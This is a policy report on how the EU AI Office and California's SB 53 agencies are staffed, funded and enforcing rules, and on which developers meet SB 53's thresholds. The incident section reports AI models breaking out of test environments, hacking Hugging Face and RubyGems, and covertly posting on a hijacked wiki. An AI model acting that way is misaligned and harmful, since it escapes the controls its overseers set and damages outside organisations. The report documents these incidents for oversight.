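The financial statement estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. The office could find 15 of them by reassigning existing employees, although the Commission described its staff as "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act. The other 38 would have to be new. The Commission considered the existing workforce sufficient only for the office's work before the amendments.

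In the summer of 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts, which it expects to fill during 2027. All are for AI Act enforcement, mainly in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. If the office filled every post and nobody left, the two units would grow from 71 people to about 111. That would still be fewer than the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

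These are probably the same posts as the 38 in the financial statement. The numbers nearly match, and in both cases the Commission wanted mainly contract staff to enforce the AI Act. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, also described an expansion of 38 people. Adding the figures would probably count the same jobs twice.

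If they are the same posts, they may add little to the oversight of systemic-risk models. The Commission said it needed the 38 posts to supervise AI systems, and the 15 existing employees it planned to move would have less time for their current work. However, the technology specialists in the 2026 call may evaluate general-purpose models as well as investigate breaches of the Act, and the Commission has not said how many of the 40 will join each unit. The call also covers operations specialists and paralegals, who would take over tasks such as tracking deadlines and sorting incoming messages. This could give technical staff more time for model evaluations.

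The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. A joint text on the 2027 budget went to the Council for approval on 17 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026).

The office's total budget is less clear than its headcount. The figure most often given is €46.5 million, which Transformer attributed to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared with the UK institute's initial £100 million. Transformer did not specify which years or costs the figure covers, so it may not be annual. It also does not show how much the office spends on systemic-risk models.

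The financial statement is more precise, but it covers only the tasks added by the amendments. The table shows the planned costs in millions of euros, including the cost of staff who would move from other work.

| Cost | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 contract agents and seconded national experts | 2.429 | 4.858 |
| 5 permanent or temporary officials | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Other administrative costs | 0.238 | 1.450 |
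| Operational spending | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | 4.107 | 7.748 |

The 2026 figure for contract agents and seconded experts is lower because it covers only six months. The 2027 figure works out at about €101,000 per person, so 40 new staff would cost about €4 million a year. The Commission planned to take most of the funds from elsewhere in the Digital Europe Programme, including the part that supports AI, and did not ask for extra money overall.

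### The scientific panel and the scientific adviser

The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. The panel advises and supports the office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Members serve for two years at a time and need a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, according to the Portuguese research funder FCT. That leaves up to 12 places for experts from elsewhere, whom the citizenship rule would normally keep off the staff.

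Its members could do some of the most specialised work. Christoph explains that the AI Office can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can also alert the office to dangers its staff have missed.

But the panel cannot take over the office's legal work, because the Commission makes all the formal decisions and its staff have to prepare them. An alert can add to their workload, since they have to assess it and may then have to organise an evaluation.

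Panel members must also be independent of AI providers. This protects the evaluations from conflicts of interest but rules out many of the people who have trained frontier models most recently. Christoph thought qualified independent evaluators were even scarcer than staff in the safety unit.

As lead scientific adviser, Abate can improve the office's testing methods and, if Petropoulos and Reddel are right, make it easier to recruit good researchers. But the job adds only one person to the office, and the safety unit had already been recruiting for about two years without a scientific adviser when Abate started.

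## The AI Office's first information requests and incident inquiries

Between August and December 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, but it does not appear to have opened one, or to have announced any model evaluations or fines. These months were the first practical test of what the office can do with about 70 enforcement staff.

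### The August requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, described the office's approach before then as very cooperative. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some accounts, including the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), date her confirmation to 29 August.

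The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Its questions covered how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. According to other reports, such as Borsa Italiana's *AI*, about 30 companies received questions on safety, transparency and copyright together. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it comes from the interview with Virkkunen.

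On either account, the number of recipients does not measure how many companies have models above 10^25 FLOP. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the other recipients presumably had no such model. The requests also left out some companies that do have one. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some for months. The number of recipients does suggest that the office supervises well over 30 providers of general-purpose models, since providers that had published their summaries and answered informally had no reason to receive the copyright questions.

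Every request must state a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, but the Commission does not appear to have said how long these companies had to respond. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv.

The Commission has not said how much material it received. If 30 companies each sent 50 pages, the office would have 1,500 pages, which a few people could read in a week or two. Checking the answers would take much longer. A developer can describe its defences against theft in a few pages, but an engineer might need weeks of access to its systems to find out whether those defences work.

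### How the office learned of incidents

The best-known incident happened in July 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, as Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) reported on 22 July. According to Huxiu, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was using the models only for internal research, with no plan to release them.

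Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission did not yet have the power to demand documents or impose fines, regardless of how many staff it had.

The table below shows how this case and four others reached the office, as far as is publicly known. It draws on Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

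| Company | What its models did | When it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacked Hugging Face during a test | July 2026 | OpenAI notified the EU |
| Anthropic | Reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations | Summer 2026 | Not known |
| OpenAI | Took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | The Commission confirmed a report on 7 September but would not say when it had arrived |
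| OpenAI | Attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, in May | 11 September | No formal report by mid-September |
| Google | Accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test | 18 September | Not known |

Outside researchers uncovered the wiki case and made the RubyGems attack public. The AI Office had not brought either to public attention, and it relies heavily on companies to tell it what their models have done.

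It is also unclear what companies have to report. The Act covers "serious incidents" but, according to Euractiv, does not define exactly how serious they must be. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case does not fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

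A broader reporting duty would give the office more reports to review. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 cases of AI out of control in July 2026, according to Borsa Italiana. Many of these are probably too minor to count as serious incidents, and some may involve companies the office does not supervise. But if companies had to report a tenth of them, the office would receive about one report a day.

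### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents about their incidents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had not named either company as a recipient in August, perhaps because it was already talking to both.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these formal requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail about the hacks and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier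 models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies had replied to the October requests by 4 December, at most about nine weeks after receiving them. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January.

The Hugging Face case would then have taken five or six months to go from public disclosure to a formal investigation. Staff shortages may have contributed, but other possible causes are the time the companies needed to reply, the lack of enforcement powers before August, and doubts about whether the Act applied.

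### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Huxiu argues that the AI Act leaves a gap because it excludes models used only for research before release and because of how it defines a provider. On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model may not yet have any of a provider's duties for that model, however dangerous it is.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks at every stage of a model's life, including during training. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. Gori described the Act as product legislation, which makes it hard to apply to a model that has never formally entered the market but has interacted with real systems.

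The answer may depend on how a company built the model it was testing. If the test model shared a pre-training run with a product already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat the two as one model and argue that it had already reached the market. The argument would be much weaker for a model from a new run. The office would need the company's training records to know which case applied.

The Commission may have another basis for pursuing the incidents. According to the people Stanciuc cites, they could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research itself. In October, legal experts had already questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

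Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedies may be of little use. It can withdraw a model from the EU market, but that has no effect on a model that was never for sale there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut the model down and now use a different one. Pandit suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping the promises they made in the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. The office could also say which safeguards it might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

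### Too few people or too little legal power

Hiring more engineers would help the office check companies' answers, test released models and look for unreported incidents. It would not settle whether the Act covers a research model, although more lawyers could help the office prepare a stronger case.

Clearer legal powers could make the staff shortage worse. If the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Act applies to models in testing, the office would have to oversee internal models as well as released ones with the same 40 or so people in its safety unit.

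Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the office already has the legal powers it needs. In September he told Soares that the Commission must give the office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to ...". Uuk said that requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

In November, three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made similar demands in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's newsletter, they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

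The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about themselves, including their compute use and test results. Verification matters for the threshold because the Commission relies on companies to estimate their own training compute. A company that estimated its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 would not have to notify the Commission until someone found the error. To find it, the office would need people who can reconstruct a training run from records of chips, running time and data.

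Some of the necessary expertise exists elsewhere in the EU. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how much compute went into it or what happened inside a company's test environment.

Well before the letter appeared, the Commission had rejected the idea that its rules were too weak. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that the Commission held the same position, that the law is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat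 of large fines or bans.

Regnier is right about the powers, which are in force, but said little about how much the office can do with them. Models released before August 2025 still have their grace period. The office wrote to more than 30 companies within about three weeks of gaining its powers, while also pursuing two of the largest developers. It has not yet shown that it can verify the companies' replies or defend a decision against a company with a large legal team.

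Such cases could take years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, described draft procedural rules in October that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. An investigation opened in January 2027 could therefore still be running in the 2030s, after some of the contract staff who started it had left at their six-year limit.

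## Which companies meet California's definitions

California publishes no register of the developers that SB 53 covers, and the law does not require any agency to keep one. Based on public evidence about training runs, revenue and safety documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are large frontier developers, and Google and Meta probably are. It is unclear whether Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers qualify, and most available estimates of their training compute are well below 10^26 FLOP.

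### What the state knows

Each developer works out for itself whether the law applies. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents, and where developers can send summaries of the risk from using their models internally. The page has no list of covered companies and no instructions for them to register.

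Cal OES must still have some idea of who the large developers are, because those developers regularly owe it summaries of their assessments. But if a company sends nothing, Cal OES can't tell whether the company falls outside the law's scope, has no assessment to summarize, or is breaking the rules.

Declarations to Cal OES could also provide a partial list of frontier developers. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, and a developer choosing this option must declare it to Cal OES, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The list would include only companies that accept they are frontier developers.

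Outsiders know less than Cal OES about which companies meet the definitions. Shortly after Newsom signed the bill, few companies had publicly disclosed passing the compute threshold, according to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated the problem. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department took public comments on this until the end of May 2026.

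### Models above 10^26 FLOP

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). By August 2026, Epoch had estimates above that threshold for at least three models. A fourth, Claude Opus 4, was above it in Epoch's mid-2025 list but no longer has an estimate.

| Model | Developer | Released | Mid-2025 estimate (FLOP) | August 2026 estimate (FLOP) |
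|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Not on the list | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose almost sixfold between the two dates, which moved OpenAI from below California's threshold to well above it. Epoch AI labels the August figures for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 "likely", meaning accurate within a factor of ten, and the one for Grok 4 "speculative", meaning within a factor of 30. Any one of the three could therefore be below 10^26, though it would be surprising if all of them were.

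The actual number of such models is almost certainly higher than three, because Epoch has no compute estimate for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027.

New flagship models don't necessarily cross California's threshold, though. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4 but about as good. One reason is that companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to another huge run.

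This uncertainty matters less for counting companies, because a developer needs only one model above 10^26 to be covered and stays covered whatever it trains next.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, so a company that presents a document as its SB 53 framework in effect accepts that it meets both the compute test and the revenue test. A general safety policy is weaker evidence, because Cal OES notes that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law.

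OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law and that it covers frontier models as the law defines them. Together with the estimate for GPT-4.5, this leaves little doubt that the law covers OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May, almost five months after the duty to publish a framework took effect, although its older Preparedness Framework was already public and may have met the requirement until then. The new framework is also OpenAI's public summary for the EU's Code of Practice.

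Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the document will serve as the company's compliance framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compute evidence alone would be inconclusive, because Epoch thought training Claude Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the law's threshold. But Anthropic has since begun buying much more compute, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of that pays for serving customers, but supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, put the cost of training the most advanced models at only hundreds of millions of dollars.

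xAI has the strongest compute evidence of any company, with two models above the threshold and the largest known training run. It is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Epoch AI lists it as SpaceXAI. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies where one controls the other or the same person controls both. Musk controlled both companies before they combined, so SpaceX's billions in revenue should also count for 2025.

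### Google and Meta

Google has very likely trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, although no public estimate puts any of its models above that threshold. The highest estimate is 5 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. To reach the threshold, Google would only have had to double that figure in three years, while the compute used to train leading language models grew about fivefold each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google also designs its own AI chips and is one of the five developers whose compute use Epoch tracks most closely.

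The evidence for Meta is slightly weaker. Epoch's preliminary estimate of Llama 4 Behemoth's training compute was about half the SB 53 threshold. Meta released a newer model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but there is no compute estimate for it. Muse Spark scores close to Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's capability index, though a high score is only indirect evidence of compute.

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle for companies of this size. The largest AI data center that Epoch knows of, which it attributes to Anthropic and Amazon, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. A training run that used the whole site at 40 percent of peak speed would pass 10^26 operations in just over four days. Companies rarely devote an entire site to one run, but at the same efficiency, a tenth of the site would pass that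 number in about six weeks.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The evidence for including Microsoft is poor, though it often appears on lists of covered companies. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed Microsoft's releases, among others, in mid-2025 and listed none of them as above even 10^25 FLOP. Selling access to OpenAI's models does not make Microsoft a covered company, because SB 53 covers those who train a model. Microsoft remains in the unclear group because it has an enormous supply of chips and the evidence is old.

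Amazon also had no model on Epoch's list, although Epoch examined its releases only briefly. Hosting Anthropic's training runs does not make Amazon the developer of the resulting models.

Estimates of training compute for Nvidia and Mistral suggest that each company would have needed a training run roughly five times larger to be covered. Nvidia's revenue is far above $500 million. Mistral has no parent company whose revenue would be added to its own, and it is unclear whether its revenue passed $500 million in 2025.

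Chinese developers appear to be further from California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Zhipu AI and ByteDance have the highest estimates among them, at about a third and a quarter of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the model would be just under the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is lower, at 5.8 × 10^24. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25, but it is speculative enough that the true figure could be above 10^26. Newer models such as Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 have no estimate.

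The table below summarizes the evidence. A company marked "Unconfirmed" in the framework column may still have published a framework, and the law may still apply to it.

| Developer | Highest Epoch estimate (FLOP) | Revenue with affiliates above $500 million | Framework published for SB 53 | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, May 2026 | Certain |
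| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (mid-2025) | Yes | Yes, December 2025 | Certain |
| xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes, with SpaceX | Unconfirmed | Certain |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Probable |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Probable |
| Microsoft | None | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Amazon | None | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
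| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Not known | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu AI | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not known | Unconfirmed | Unclear |

"Certain" here means as certain as anyone can be without seeing the companies' training records.

### The estimate of five to eight companies

A common figure for the number of covered companies is five to eight. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives this figure without showing how it was reached, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as examples.

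Brookings's range is reasonable, because the certain and probable companies make five, and adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia makes eight. But the reasoning behind it looks shaky. Brookings also says that no current model reaches 10^26 FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Grok 3 had passed the threshold months before the bill became law, and GPT-4, from 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold amount. If Brookings were right about the models, the law would cover only companies that had begun a training run above the threshold, and possibly none.

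A company has to meet the law's compute test first, and its revenue then decides which tier it falls into. Brookings may have arrived at its number by treating revenue above $500 million as a separate way to qualify. That would explain why its named examples include Microsoft, which has high revenue but no known model that meets the compute test, and leave out xAI, which has the two clearest cases of models that do.

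The best single estimate for December 2026 is therefore five large frontier developers, with three as a firm minimum. No frontier developer is publicly known to be in the lower tier, which covers those with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $500 million or less.

### Cases the definitions make difficult

A developer is covered from the start of training if it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, according to the definition in *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Outsiders cannot see what a company intends, so a company may become a frontier developer before the public knows about its model. If the company is large, its framework could be the first public sign. The definition does not address runs that stop early. A company that planned to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 3 × 10^25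 has still begun training a frontier model, so on a literal reading it remains covered.

Like the AI Act, California's law counts fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's total compute. A model first trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed California's 10^26 threshold after another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes another's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier *model* includes the original training run, which might suggest that even a start-up making a small change would qualify. But the definition of a frontier *developer* refers to the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that the start-up would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself. The second reading fits the law's aim of sparing small companies much better. The question has little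 practical effect while the leading open models are as small as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would matter a great deal if a company released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because thousands of others might then modify it.

A laboratory that trains a frontier model and has $20 million in sales is a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $2 billion, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold. Buying a tenth of a start-up does not normally give an investor control, so the investor's revenue would not count. The affiliate rule applies only to revenue, so a company does not become a developer just because another company in its group trained a model.

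A highly valued start-up with little revenue can train a frontier model and still be in California's lower tier, because the law doesn't consider a company's valuation or how much it has raised. For example, a start-up might raise $4 billion at a $30 billion valuation, earn $40 million in 2026 and begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027. It would then be a frontier developer in the lower tier and would not have to publish a framework or send internal-use summaries. If it earned $700 million in 2027, it would move to the upper tier in January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It could therefore have a frontier model and high revenue for up to a year with only the lighter duties. This is probably the most important gap in the revenue test, since investors can fund a training run long before customers do.

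SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person" who trains a frontier model and does not specify where that person must be. Anthropic describes the law as applying to those who build the most powerful systems "in California", which is narrower than the definition. The AI Act, by contrast, explicitly tests whether a model is on the EU market. A foreign company that sells subscriptions to Californians would struggle to argue that it has no connection with the state. A company that only posts its model's weights online could argue this more easily. The Attorney General might find it difficult to collect a penalty from either. No Chinese model is known to have passed the threshold, so California has not yet needed to settle whether the law covers foreign developers.

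### How the Legislature narrowed the group

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" as any company that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, after objections from industry groups, the threshold had risen to $500 million.

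That increase does not seem to have removed any company that would be covered today, because no developer with a model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training is known to have annual revenue between $100 million and $500 million. It will mainly affect newcomers, which can now reach five times as much revenue before the full duties apply.

The September version also brought back some companies that the July amendment would have excluded. Under that amendment, a developer below the revenue line would not have been a large developer and would have had none of a large developer's duties. The final law puts such companies in the lower tier, which has lighter duties. The two tiers together cover as wide a group as the original compute test, but the top tier is narrower.

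A less noticed change probably reduced paperwork more. The July version applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, including those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. It would have required OpenAI, for example, to publish a transparency report when releasing a model like gpt-oss-120b, an open model that took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train. The final law drops that requirement for such models and only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving them. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is right, even a company's flagship model could be exempt.

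## California's enforcement bodies: staff and money for SB 53

California's budget plan for 2026-27 funds 11 posts for SB 53: eight at the Department of Justice (DOJ), two at Cal OES and one at the Department of Technology. Together they cost a little over $3 million in the first year. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who heads the DOJ, has sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, but seems to have relied mainly on older laws. No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

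### Who does what

Cal OES receives incident reports and summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models. The Attorney General sues for penalties and summarizes whistleblowers' reports every year, and the Department of Technology, the state's IT agency, advises the Legislature on the law's definitions. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which makes leaks less likely but also makes it harder for the people who handle the summaries to ask colleagues for help.

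### Eleven posts in very large agencies

The governor's budget proposal for 2026-27 included 1,914 positions for Cal OES and 6,093 for the DOJ, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Ten of these roughly 8,000 positions, or about one in 800, are for SB 53. The rest are for the agencies' other work. Cal OES coordinates the state's disaster response and runs its 911 system, and a third of its positions are for grants and disaster funding. The DOJ runs background checks on gun buyers, provides forensic services to local police, keeps the state's criminal records and represents state agencies in court.

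The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists the SB 53 positions in the final agreement that legislative leaders and the governor reached in June. The table compares them with the cost estimates in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 2025 analysis of the bill's final text.

| Agency | Posts | Money in 2026-27 | Money in later years | Estimate in September 2025 |
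|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year | At least the low hundreds of thousands, if it hires staff for enforcement |
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year | Possibly the low millions a year |
| Department of Technology | 1 | Cost of the post, plus $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants | Cost of the post | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |

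The same plan gives Cal OES $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations, slightly more than it gives the agency for SB 53.

The money is for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026, six months after the law took effect. The state appears to have earmarked nothing for those six months, and the agencies do not seem to have said how many of the posts they have filled.

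The DOJ first asked for eight posts in 2025, while the bill was still before the Legislature. It wanted attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for its Consumer Protection Section, plus money for outside consultants (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). If the eight posts in the budget follow that plan, none is for an AI researcher, and most expertise on how frontier models behave would have to come from the consultants.

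The Department of Technology's single post is for a manager. An April agenda of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) lists duties that include assessing the risks that frontier models pose to California, following federal and international standards, and consulting academics, advocates and industry. The manager is also the department's main contact for Cal OES and the Attorney General. The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, so a manager who started in July would have had six months to write it. The $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants covers only one year, so unless the state renews it, the manager will have to prepare the second report without their help.

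### Why the DOJ has most of the posts

The bill's history probably explains the split between the DOJ and Cal OES, which looks odd because Cal OES has more of the routine work. Until September 2025, the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The DOJ estimated that this version would cost it about $2 million a year, including setting up a reporting system and reviewing the reports, and told the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations that it could not absorb the cost.

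Late amendments then moved incident reporting to Cal OES, but the DOJ still received its eight posts and slightly more money than it had first estimated. Cal OES received less than the "low millions" given as a possible cost in the September analysis. The governor's administration told the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee that the amendments came too late for the original cost analysis to include Cal OES.

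This staffing may still be reasonable. There are about five large frontier developers and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so two people may be able to read everything that arrives. Lawsuits take far more work, and the California Legislature's analysis noted that the DOJ's enforcement costs depend mostly on whether the Attorney General decides to sue. Without the incident reports to handle, the DOJ's eight staff have more time for investigations than the original plan allowed.

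The DOJ's budget request for another new task, pursuing illegal online gambling, gives some idea of what eight posts can do. The DOJ requested three posts, two of them for lawyers. With those and outside consultants, it expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At that rate, eight posts could handle between two and five cases at once, though a case against a frontier developer would probably be harder than most gambling cases.

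The DOJ can also bring in staff from elsewhere when a case is important enough. Its November complaint against OpenAI names eight of its lawyers besides Bonta. If the SB 53 posts include analysts, IT specialists and secretaries, as the DOJ planned, they can't account for all eight. So the earmarked posts understate how many staff the DOJ can put on one big case, but it can't do this for many cases at once because those lawyers have other work.

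### SB 69 and the expertise the DOJ did not get

In 2025 the Legislature considered SB 69, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have given the DOJ many more AI specialists. It would have required the department to designate a team for AI law and policy, and to recruit or train legal and technical staff who understood machine learning. The team would have worked with universities, civil rights organizations and other state agencies, and the DOJ would have reported on its AI work every year.

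The DOJ estimated that it would need 28 positions for this, costing $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). Two policy committees had approved the bill with no votes against it, but it was held in committee in August 2025 and went no further.

SB 69 would have cost more than three times as much a year as the DOJ now gets for SB 53. Not all of the 28 staff would have worked on frontier developers, since the bill covered every AI issue the department might face, including criminal cases. But the SB 53 team could have consulted them on technical questions. According to the committee's analysis, the expert group Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 mostly made recommendations about regulating companies rather than building expertise inside government.

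### The first year of enforcement

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received. Its first annual report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026. The annual report may reveal little because it will be anonymized and may omit reports from the public, which Cal OES does not have to review.

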